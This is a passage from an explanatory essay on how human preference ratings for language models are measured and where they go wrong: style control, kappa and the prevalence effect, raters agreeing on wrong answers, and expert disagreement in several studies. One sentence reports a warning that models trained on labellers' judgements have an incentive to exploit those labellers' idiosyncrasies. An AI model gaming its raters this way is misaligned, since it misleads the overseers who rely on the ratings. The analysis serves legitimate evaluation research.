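Leaderboards can correct for the cues that they can measure. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, for Chatbot Arena. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B + γz)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ measures how much voters reward that difference. For length, z starts as

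(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which the analysts then rescale. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Headings, bold text and lists each get a term of the same form. A single fit then estimates the models' scores and the style coefficients together. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the fit attributes part of those wins to length and gives the models less credit for them.

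Length mattered far more than layout, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation of the length measure, a model whose answer is one unit longer beats an otherwise equal model 56% of the time. That advantage is modest in a single vote, but it was enough to change a crowded ranking. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. The top model kept its place. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini are small versions of larger models, so style had plausibly inflated their rankings.

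The correction can also go too far. LMSYS points out that length and quality may have a common cause, such as a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. Because the regression captures only that longer answers win, it may attribute wins to length when they were due to the explanation. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the two effects.

Even a perfect correction for style would not reveal errors that voters missed. Suppose two models write answers of the same length, formatting and tone, but one misstates drug interactions twice as often and voters can't tell. The votes split evenly, the style difference z is zero in every comparison, and the fit gives the models equal scores with or without the style terms. Style control changes how much the fit attributes votes to style, but the drug interaction errors didn't affect any votes.

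In the worked example, removing every misleading cue would bring g back to 0.5 and raise rater accuracy from 0.467 to 0.59. This matters because it turns a misleading signal into a weak one that more votes can strengthen. Raising accuracy above 0.59 requires either a larger D, which means raters who see more of the errors, or cues that favour correct answers. In practice the gain will be smaller, because analysts can only adjust for cues they thought to record. Tokens and headings are easy to count, but confidence, the cue for which Hosking and colleagues found the clearest effect on error marking, is harder to quantify.

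### Wording and judgements of harm

Surface features also sway judgements that have no correct answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two datasets of human ratings in *Position*, which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Raters have to enter a number even when they have no real basis for a preference.

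In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One pair asked for steps to make a nuclear reactor more reactive while defeating its safety systems. The first prompt mentioned overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. Of the 91 people who rated both, 24% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the average rating was 80 for the first and 65 for the second.

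A second pair of prompts, about finding weaknesses in closed-source software, produced large swings in nearly as many raters (22%), but the swings cancelled out and the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49. A bigger panel would make an average like this steadier, but it would mostly reproduce the shift between the reactor prompts, because their wording moved the average itself.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdicts. For each rater, they divided the variation in harm ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation across random sets of prompts the same person had rated. Raters with a below-median ratio judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority classification between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with panels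 of five, reported in the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did. It isn't clear how those counts relate to the 18.6%.

These flips concern values rather than facts. There is no answer key for whether a prompt is harmful, so rater accuracy in the sense used here isn't defined, and the flips don't show that the remaining raters were right. The ratio is also a debatable measure of consistency. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will vary more than one who condemns them all, and so may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

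## What agreement among raters shows and what it conceals

Few rating projects establish which answer in a pair is wrong, so most check their raters by comparing them with one another. A project trusts the ratings if two people usually choose the same answer, and rewrites the instructions or replaces people if they often differ. This check costs little because it doesn't require a record of the correct answers. But it measures consistency rather than correctness, and raters who all miss the same errors can be highly consistent.

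### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, written p_o, is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Two people tossing coins over pairs of answers would still agree half the time, so 60% is a poor result for a choice between two options and a good one for a choice among ten. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used every label as often as they actually did, but without looking at the items. Suppose two raters each pick the left-hand answer half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. Then p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.46. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. For ratings on a scale, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

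Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can make a large difference. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the human ratings matched those of the two closest models on 79% of items, but kappa between human and model ratings was only 0.34 to 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and is the share of their variation that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

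The ICC can be calculated for single ratings or for averages. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had a modest ICC of about 0.5, while the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. Averaging normally raises the ICC. If a single rating has an ICC of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of ten has 0.91. Averaging reduces the effect of each rater's individual quirks, but if all the raters like long answers, long answers also get higher averages, and the ICC counts the effect of length as a difference between the items.

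James (2026) makes the same distinction between reliability and validity in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics. Raters can apply a scheme consistently without measuring what it was meant to measure. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may inflate it by pushing raters towards superficial judgements.

### The same raters on rarer errors

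Agreement can also change when the raters don't. Suppose two raters inspect single answers and flag those that seem to contain an error. Each catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers, and their mistakes are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

In a batch of 1,000 answers from a weak model, 500 contain an error. Each rater flags 400 of those, plus 50 sound answers. In a batch of 1,000 from a better model, only 50 answers contain an error, and each rater flags 40 of those, plus 95 sound answers.

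| | Errors in 50% of answers | Errors in 5% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 30% |

The raters agree on 68% of flawed answers (both flag or both miss) and on 82% of sound ones, so raw agreement rises only because a larger share of the answers are sound. Kappa falls because each rater now leaves about 87% of answers unflagged. Two people who rarely flag anything often agree by chance, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) rises from 0.51 to 0.77.

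This is the prevalence effect, also known as the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1 is a common remedy. For two labels, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers flagged, so the estimate shrinks when flags become rare. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) prefers AC1 for rare topics, and *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on recommending legal documents, argues that the related AC2 stays stable when one label dominates. In the example, though, AC1 moves in the opposite direction from kappa and is no more stable, so someone reading it alone would conclude that the raters had improved.

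The low kappa also reflects a real problem. Seven in ten flags are now false alarms, so anyone acting on them is right to trust them less. The 80% and 10% figures stay constant, but nobody can calculate them without knowing which answers contain errors.

*The EpisTwin* (2026) is an example of reading too much into these statistics. The paper describes an AI system that answers questions about a user's personal data, and it uses four language models to judge the answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 93% of verdicts, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.73. The paper plausibly attributes the lower kappas to the scarcity of negative verdicts, but it then treats the judges' consensus as proof that the system works, even though judges that pass nearly every answer will almost always agree, whether or not the answers are right.

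The prevalence effect has little influence on preference ratings, because the left and right answers win about equally often, which keeps chance agreement (p_e) close to 0.5. The effect matters when raters mark errors separately, since errors may be rare. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, flagged factual errors in only 2% to 7% of answers.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Preference ratings have a different problem. Take the stronger model from the earlier worked example again, and only pairs in which exactly one answer has a serious error. Generalists can see the error in 18% of these pairs (D = 0.18). Assume that visibility is shared, so that if one generalist can see an error, they all can. In the other 82% of pairs, each generalist independently picks the more polished answer 90% of the time. Polish is uninformative here, meaning that the flawed answer is the more polished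 one in half of the pairs. Then

agreement = 0.18 + 0.82 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.85

accuracy = 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59

Two generalists agree on 85% of the pairs but are right on only 59%. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because kappa is still 0.70, which conventionally counts as "substantial" agreement. If the same generalists tossed coins whenever they saw no error, they would be equally accurate but agree on only 59% of the pairs.

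For the weak model, where D was 0.74, the same habits give 95% agreement and 87% accuracy. Between the two models, agreement falls by 10 points while accuracy falls by 28. A manager who watches only agreement would see a slight decline and might attribute it to harder prompts.

Many projects send disputed pairs to a more senior reviewer, but here the reviewer would never see 82% of the wrong ratings, because they occur in pairs where two generalists agree on the flawed answer. Such pairs make up 34% of all pairs and 39% of the pairs on which the two generalists agree.

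Now suppose that experts see 95% of surface errors and 80% of domain errors, which gives D = 0.815 for the stronger model. Assume that they see everything the generalists see and that they follow polish in the same way when they see nothing. Two experts agree on 97% of pairs and are right on 91%. An expert and a generalist agree on

0.18 + 0.635 × 0.5 + 0.185 × 0.82 = 0.65

of them. In the middle group, 63.5% of the pairs, only the expert sees the error, and the generalist matches the expert's choice only when the sound answer happens to be the more polished one. Generalists look consistent among themselves, and so do experts. It takes a comparison between the groups to reveal that something is wrong.

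It is a strong assumption that generalists all see the same errors. If each saw a different, random 18% of the errors, two of them would agree on 73% of pairs, and their accuracy would still be 59%. Yet if raters erred independently and every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would imply that they were right either 84% or 16% of the time. The same level of agreement could therefore come from very useful raters or nearly useless ones.

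The rate at which two raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When they disagree about a pair with one right choice, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + p_o)/2, where p_o is the share of pairs on which they agree. At 73% agreement, the limit is 86.5%. Their accuracy can still be low when agreement is high, because both raters can make the same wrong choice.

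### What the early projects reported

Developers have published agreement figures since preference tuning began, usually as a sign of data quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with Scale AI's labelers on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task, where guessing would have given 25%. Corrected for chance, those figures are 0.17 and 0.28, assuming every option was equally likely. The paper also warns that testing a model with the same pool of people who trained it is "perilous", because the model has an incentive to exploit idiosyncrasies of the labelling. Agreement within that pool wouldn't expose the problem, since the labelers may share those idiosyncrasies.

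In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. When three labelers judged the same pair, their most common choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. So some of the disagreement with the researchers came from mistakes or personal preferences that the labelers didn't share.

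Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors whose ratings trained InstructGPT and called it quite high. A second group, hired from the same vendors without taking the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the stated margins of error, but it doesn't show that the unscreened raters were better. They may have applied a simpler standard, or the screening may have selected people who noticed more things to disagree about.

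Bai and colleagues described the 63% agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers, measured on about 320 examples, as poor compared with earlier work. Corrected for chance, it is about 0.26, close to the 0.28 of the 2019 summarisation task. But the 63% measures agreement between two groups of raters, whereas InstructGPT's 73% measures agreement within one. Either unseen errors or different ideas of what "helpful" means would make agreement lower between groups than within one, and Anthropic had deliberately let its workers define the word by their own intuitions.

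In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, over roughly 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (the version of AC1 for ordered scales), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was near the bottom of that range for models with similar win rates, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better. We should therefore expect agreement to fall as competing models converge, even if raters miss no errors. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about the subjects in which unseen errors are most likely.

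### Experts, crowdworkers and language models on empathy

A more informative design has several groups judge the same material. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a personal difficulty and another responds. Each dataset had its own framework, a short list of questions such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the other person's emotions, for a total of 21 questions across the four.

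Three experts each gave 1,050 ratings, answering every question for the relevant conversations. Two were senior communications professors, the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three are authors of the paper. The 2,844 crowd ratings came mainly from the original datasets, with between one and eleven crowdworkers per conversation. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also rated everything, using instructions and three examples scored by experts. These models are now well out of date, but they aren't essential to the study's findings about people.

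Kumar and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa for each question. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table of results supports 0.33.) The median rating of three experts is steadier than any one expert's rating and therefore easier to agree with, so the comparison slightly overstates how well Gemini does relative to the experts and probably understates the crowd's shortfall.

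The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts read as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but another said the reply validated emotions, a third said it encouraged elaboration, and a fourth said it demonstrated understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the same response. No pair of experts split in that way, although conversations with many crowdworkers had more chances to produce such a split.

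The usual remedies, training crowdworkers and averaging their ratings, did not close the gap with experts. Crowdworkers on one dataset had received up to an hour of training with feedback, but they still fell short of the experts even on a question as plain as whether the reply explored the person's feelings. For another dataset, the researchers averaged the ratings of several crowdworkers, and the averages also fell short. This is what one would expect if crowdworkers share a way of reading the replies, such as giving people credit for good intentions, rather than making independent mistakes.

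Still, the crowd did well on some questions. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, its kappa with the median expert was 0.70, higher than between any two experts (0.35 to 0.56). Experts agreed less with each other when they had to guess at someone's understanding than when they judged something visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Their kappas were lowest, at 0.11 to 0.41, on whether the replies were easy to understand. This may be the prevalence effect again, if nearly all the replies were easy to understand.

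High agreement among experts did not settle who was right, either. One of the datasets asks how far a reply would make the person feel understood, validated or cared for, and the people who received the replies had answered six of these questions themselves. The crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the recipients' and the crowd's ratings, making them artificially similar. They may be right, but the questions are about how the recipient would feel, so it is odd to trust the recipients' ratings less than the experts'. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on questions of this kind (mostly 0.4 to 0.7), so they were consistently measuring something, but it may have been skill in empathic communication rather than its effect on the recipient.

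The study shows that untrained raters can differ from experts in a systematic way that training and averaging don't remove. It also shows why such a difference doesn't necessarily mean the generalists are wrong. It doesn't test whether raters can spot domain errors.

### Telling the causes of falling agreement apart

When agreement falls from one model to the next, the two answers may have become nearly equal in quality, the raters may no longer see the errors, or they may have different tastes. The causes call for different responses. Nearly equal answers need more ratings or harder prompts, unseen errors need raters who can see them, and differing taste may need nothing at all beyond recording who prefers what. Four tests help to separate them:

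| Test | Nearly equal answers | Unseen errors | Differing taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rater judges the pair again | Choice often changes | Choice changes if the rater guesses, repeats if the rater follows a cue | Choice repeats |
| Agreement within and between groups | About equally low | Experts agree with each other more than with generalists | Raters form camps, which may or may not follow expertise |
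| Experts relabel the pairs | Few serious errors | Serious errors that generalists overlooked | Few serious errors, but clear preferences |
| Planted domain errors | Raters catch them | Raters miss them | Raters catch them |

A person with settled taste should agree with their own earlier choices more than with other people's. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) came close to testing this on 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Two annotators, from a group of 33 recruited from a graduate computer science course, judged each pair. They chose the same option (one reply, the other, or neither) 59% of the time. On a separate occasion, the same annotators scored each reply on its own from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by their scores matched their stated preferences 60% of the time, so strict agreement with oneself was hardly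 better than with another annotator. The weighted kappas differed somewhat more, at 0.50 and 0.40 respectively.

Taken at face value, most of the disagreement did not come from raters having different settled tastes. But the format changed between the two occasions, and equal scores count as "neither", so the study's design caused some of the inconsistency. A cleaner test would show raters the identical pair again after a few weeks, with the sides swapped. Even that test couldn't distinguish taste from reliance on a surface cue, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

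Another way to detect mixed criteria is to ask about each one separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed 61.7% of the time. When they rated helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the two. Agreement also varies by task. Raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target, and less on two open-ended tasks.

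*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two raters from each group judged every pair. The experts often disagreed with each other, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed. Even on these pairs, the groups reached different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

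In the worked example, opposite winners would make up about 32% of the unanimous pairs. This is compatible with the MultiPref figure, because every pair in the example has one serious error and MultiPref doesn't record which pairs do. Jha also found that the pools diverged about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. This is some evidence against near-equal answers being the main cause, though a better model can still give an equal or worse answer to a particular prompt.

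Rankings can hide such differences. Both pools put the six models in the same order because many of the reversals cancelled out. Jha estimates that switching pools would change at least one model's position 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six and 86% of the time on a leaderboard of ten. The estimate assumes evenly spaced models and extrapolates from only six, but it is a good reason not to treat matching rankings as evidence that two pools judge individual answers the same way.

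A gap between experts and generalists is still ambiguous, as the empathy study shows. Experts might share a professional preference, such as for short answers with caveats. They would then agree with each other and differ from generalists even if neither group missed an error.

Experts who relabel a sample of pairs have to say what is wrong with an answer as well as which one they prefer. If they can name a serious error and support it with a source, a calculation or a failed test, their disagreement with the generalists isn't just a matter of taste. The project can then calculate rater accuracy on the sample directly. The sample must include pairs on which the generalists agreed, because most of the wrong ratings in the worked example are on those pairs.

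Raters' claims of expertise also need checking. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students with relevant training got 80.8%. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers had misunderstood what kind of expertise the recruitment form meant. If the researchers had used the self-described experts to check the others, they would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that expertise made no difference.

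The most direct way to test whether raters notice errors is to give them pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. An expert takes a sound answer and changes a dose, a legal condition or a step in a calculation, without altering the length, tone or layout. The other answer should be a different sound answer to the same prompt, because raters comparing two near-identical texts would spot the changed words and know where to look. If the expert chooses at random which of the two answers to corrupt, surface cues favour neither on average, and raters who miss every error will be right half the time. The share of errors visible to raters is then D = 2a − 1, where a is their accuracy. About 370 ratings, each on a different pair, would estimate an accuracy near 0.59 to within 5 percentage points, and D to within 10.

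Many projects already use test items, but mostly easy ones. *HREF* (2024) admitted only raters who judged at least nine out of ten "easily distinguishable" pairs correctly. Those raters agreed with each other 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) mixed random replies and light rephrasings of the human-written reply into a set of model replies. Five raters judged each reply. Average kappa was 0.33, and agreement was highest on the planted items, which they took as confirmation that the ratings were sound. Tests like these catch people who aren't reading, but a rater could pass both without being able to recognise a domain error.

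A useful set of planted errors would contain both surface errors, such as contradictions, and domain errors, such as wrong doses. Raters who miss the contradictions aren't paying attention, while those who catch them but miss the wrong doses lack the expertise to spot the domain errors. The main weakness of planting is that the mistakes an expert invents may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes. Expert relabelling can remedy this, because each model error it uncovers can become a test item for the next group of raters.

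## What disagreement among experts shows

Having experts relabel a sample of pairs helps only if the experts agree on which answer is better, and often they don't. In MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare crowdworkers with screened experts, two experts who judged the same comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Replacing generalists with experts therefore doesn't guarantee a single standard, and the developer still has to find out what the experts disagree about.

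### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two doctors compare two chatbot answers to a 78-year-old who can't sleep. One answer recommends an over-the-counter antihistamine and gives a dose. The other suggests a change of routine and a visit to a doctor. The first doctor prefers the antihistamine answer and the second prefers the other. There are at least four possible explanations:

- a slip: the first doctor skimmed past the patient's age
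- unclear instructions: the form asked for the "better" answer, which the first doctor took to mean more informative and the second took to mean safer
- different depth of knowledge: the second doctor specialises in older patients and knows that sedating antihistamines can cause confusion and falls
- different professional principles: they agree on the facts, but the second doctor thinks a chatbot shouldn't recommend medicines to a stranger

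Slips are mostly random, so a second look or a few more raters will remove most of them. Shorter sessions may also help. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists agreed poorly when they marked evaluative language in TED talks. The paper suggests fatigue and lack of interest as reasons, but also that some trainees didn't understand the specialised topics, a problem that rest wouldn't fix.

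Clearer wording reduces disagreement about the task itself. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between a non-expert and a professional annotation team who labelled the same 90 items in an astronomy project. It attributes part of the disagreement to the phrase "substantially resolved", because the codebook didn't specify how sceptical a reader should be. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised unanimous agreement on correctness from 61% to 75%. *Thomson* (2026) recommends closing gaps in the guidelines before using any expert time, then having experts rate independently before any discussion, and then reconciling only selected items. Experts who talk first may agree only because one of them was more persuasive.

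When experts disagree because they know different things, a developer can choose experts closer to the question and ask them for evidence. If a specialist produces a guideline on antihistamines and the risk of falls, a doctor who disagreed will probably concede. But no such guideline can settle whether a chatbot should recommend medicines at all. A developer can impose a rule on that, which will make the ratings more consistent but won't show that the doctors who disliked the rule were wrong.

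### Professionals comparing finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models and several rivals on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and journalism. For 220 tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then compared unlabelled work by models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source from the style, and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

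The researchers scored agreement as 1 when two graders gave the same verdict, 0.5 when only one of them declared a tie, and 0 when they picked opposite winners. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. InstructGPT's contractors had a similar rate, 73%, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison.

To see how serious the models' failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts to rate its work. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's, so many of these losses were differences of degree. Graders could also consider style and format as well as accuracy, which gave them more room to disagree.

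Agreement was highest for the least capable models, partly because the human's work usually beat theirs, and graders agree more often by chance when one side usually wins (the prevalence effect). GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, they would agree 52% of the time.

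Experts agreed less often in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. The researchers hired four computer scientists and a mathematician through Upwork. For each research question, two experts read long reports by three AI systems and ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the 600 pairs of reports.

A footnote in the paper gives agreement as 82.9% when one expert's tie against the other's win earns half credit. This can't be right if both figures cover the same pairs, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise the total to only 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%. The experts would then have chosen opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and half credit would give about 69%, close to the GDPval figure.

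Much of the disagreement came from comparing systems of similar quality. Agreement was 55.3% when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% when comparing the best with the worst. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a related result for sorting texts into categories. Agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models also disagreed about, and agreement between the study's non-expert coders fell similarly. Some items are hard for everyone, so we can infer little about anyone's principles from disagreement about them.

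Still, experts in the study of research reports also had different priorities. They ranked the reports overall and scored relevance, coverage and citations separately. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. This looks like a difference in principle, although the evidence is at most about 30 pairs per expert.

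### Near-experts and deep experts

The same study tested whether an expert's familiarity with the topic matters. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists each chose five existing questions within or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts wrote five new questions, ideally about their own research. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, also scored the reports. Its scores matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%.

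The researchers conclude that the model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't reproduce the judgement of someone who knows the topic intimately. This is plausible because the judge grades coverage against a checklist that another language model compiled from candidate points. If the available reports all omit an important result, the checklist may omit it too. A near-expert could easily miss the same gap, but someone who has worked on the question would probably notice it.

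In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdicts about equally often (15% to 17% of the time). In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's verdict, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. The near-experts may have learned from the judge's reasoning, or they may have simply deferred to it. Jha found a similar pattern on MultiPref, where three LLM judges agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority.

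The explanation is stronger than the evidence for the gap itself. With only 60 and 75 pairs in the two settings, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points. The questions, one of the systems and part of the panel also differed between the settings. The judge agreed with deep experts more about relevance (54.7% against 43.3%) but less about whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%).

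### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

These studies don't show why individual experts disagreed, but Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked theirs in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user describes a mental health problem, varying its severity and how openly the user talks about it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses on eight factors without knowing which model had written them.

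The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings before starting, but their agreement was still poor. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the single-rater intraclass correlation. On the written scale, 5 is always the best score, so a 5 for harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
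| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

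By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is fair at best.

Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, which were the subject of seven of the ten most disputed responses. Ratings lay on average 0.60 points from the mean for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. However, responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations drew as much disagreement as those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

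In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might lead a person to close the chat and never seek help. Rater C emphasised cultural context and that a chatbot knows almost nothing about the user's circumstances.

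The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries, meaning how well a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. Rater C gave a high score only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so C gave 92% of all responses a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C scored 163 at 2.

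The wording of the scale may explain part of this clash. Level 2 describes a response that both lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 describes one that both states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C seems to have scored it by the disclaimer and A by the referral. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably bring near-total agreement on both. The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that dispute is narrower than a reader might infer from an ICC of 0.087.

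The account of C as the strictest rater also has a problem. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, but high scores on their scale mean less danger. Unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the responses safer than the other two raters did. C's low overall average depends on the boundaries factor. Without it, C averages 3.85 and B 3.79.

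The low ICCs probably overstate how much the experts would disagree in preference ratings. This version of the ICC counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, but if A gives every response one point more than C does, they will still choose the same answer from every pair. C gave nearly every response a 2 on boundaries, so two responses picked at random would both get a 2 about 85% of the time. C would usually see a tie on that factor rather than prefer the response A rated lower. The psychiatrists didn't compare pairs, so we don't know how often they would have picked opposite answers.

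The scores also don't show whether the psychiatrists would miss serious errors or disagree about them. The ICC for correctness was only 0.204, but all three averages were near 4. Experts can disagree about whether a response deserves a 4 or a 5 and still agree on which responses are dangerously wrong.

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are too few to represent the outlooks in their profession. With one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so some of the disagreement could be slips.

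Mental health is also an unusually hard case. In field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual, kappas between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though the clinicians could see the patient. The experts in this study had only one isolated message, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people behind it. A fuller description of the user would probably remove some disagreement. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which seems right. It shows that calibrated experts can still disagree widely in one important field, but it gives no reason to expect similar disagreement about a drug interaction or a step in a proof.

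### Stated principles and actual scores

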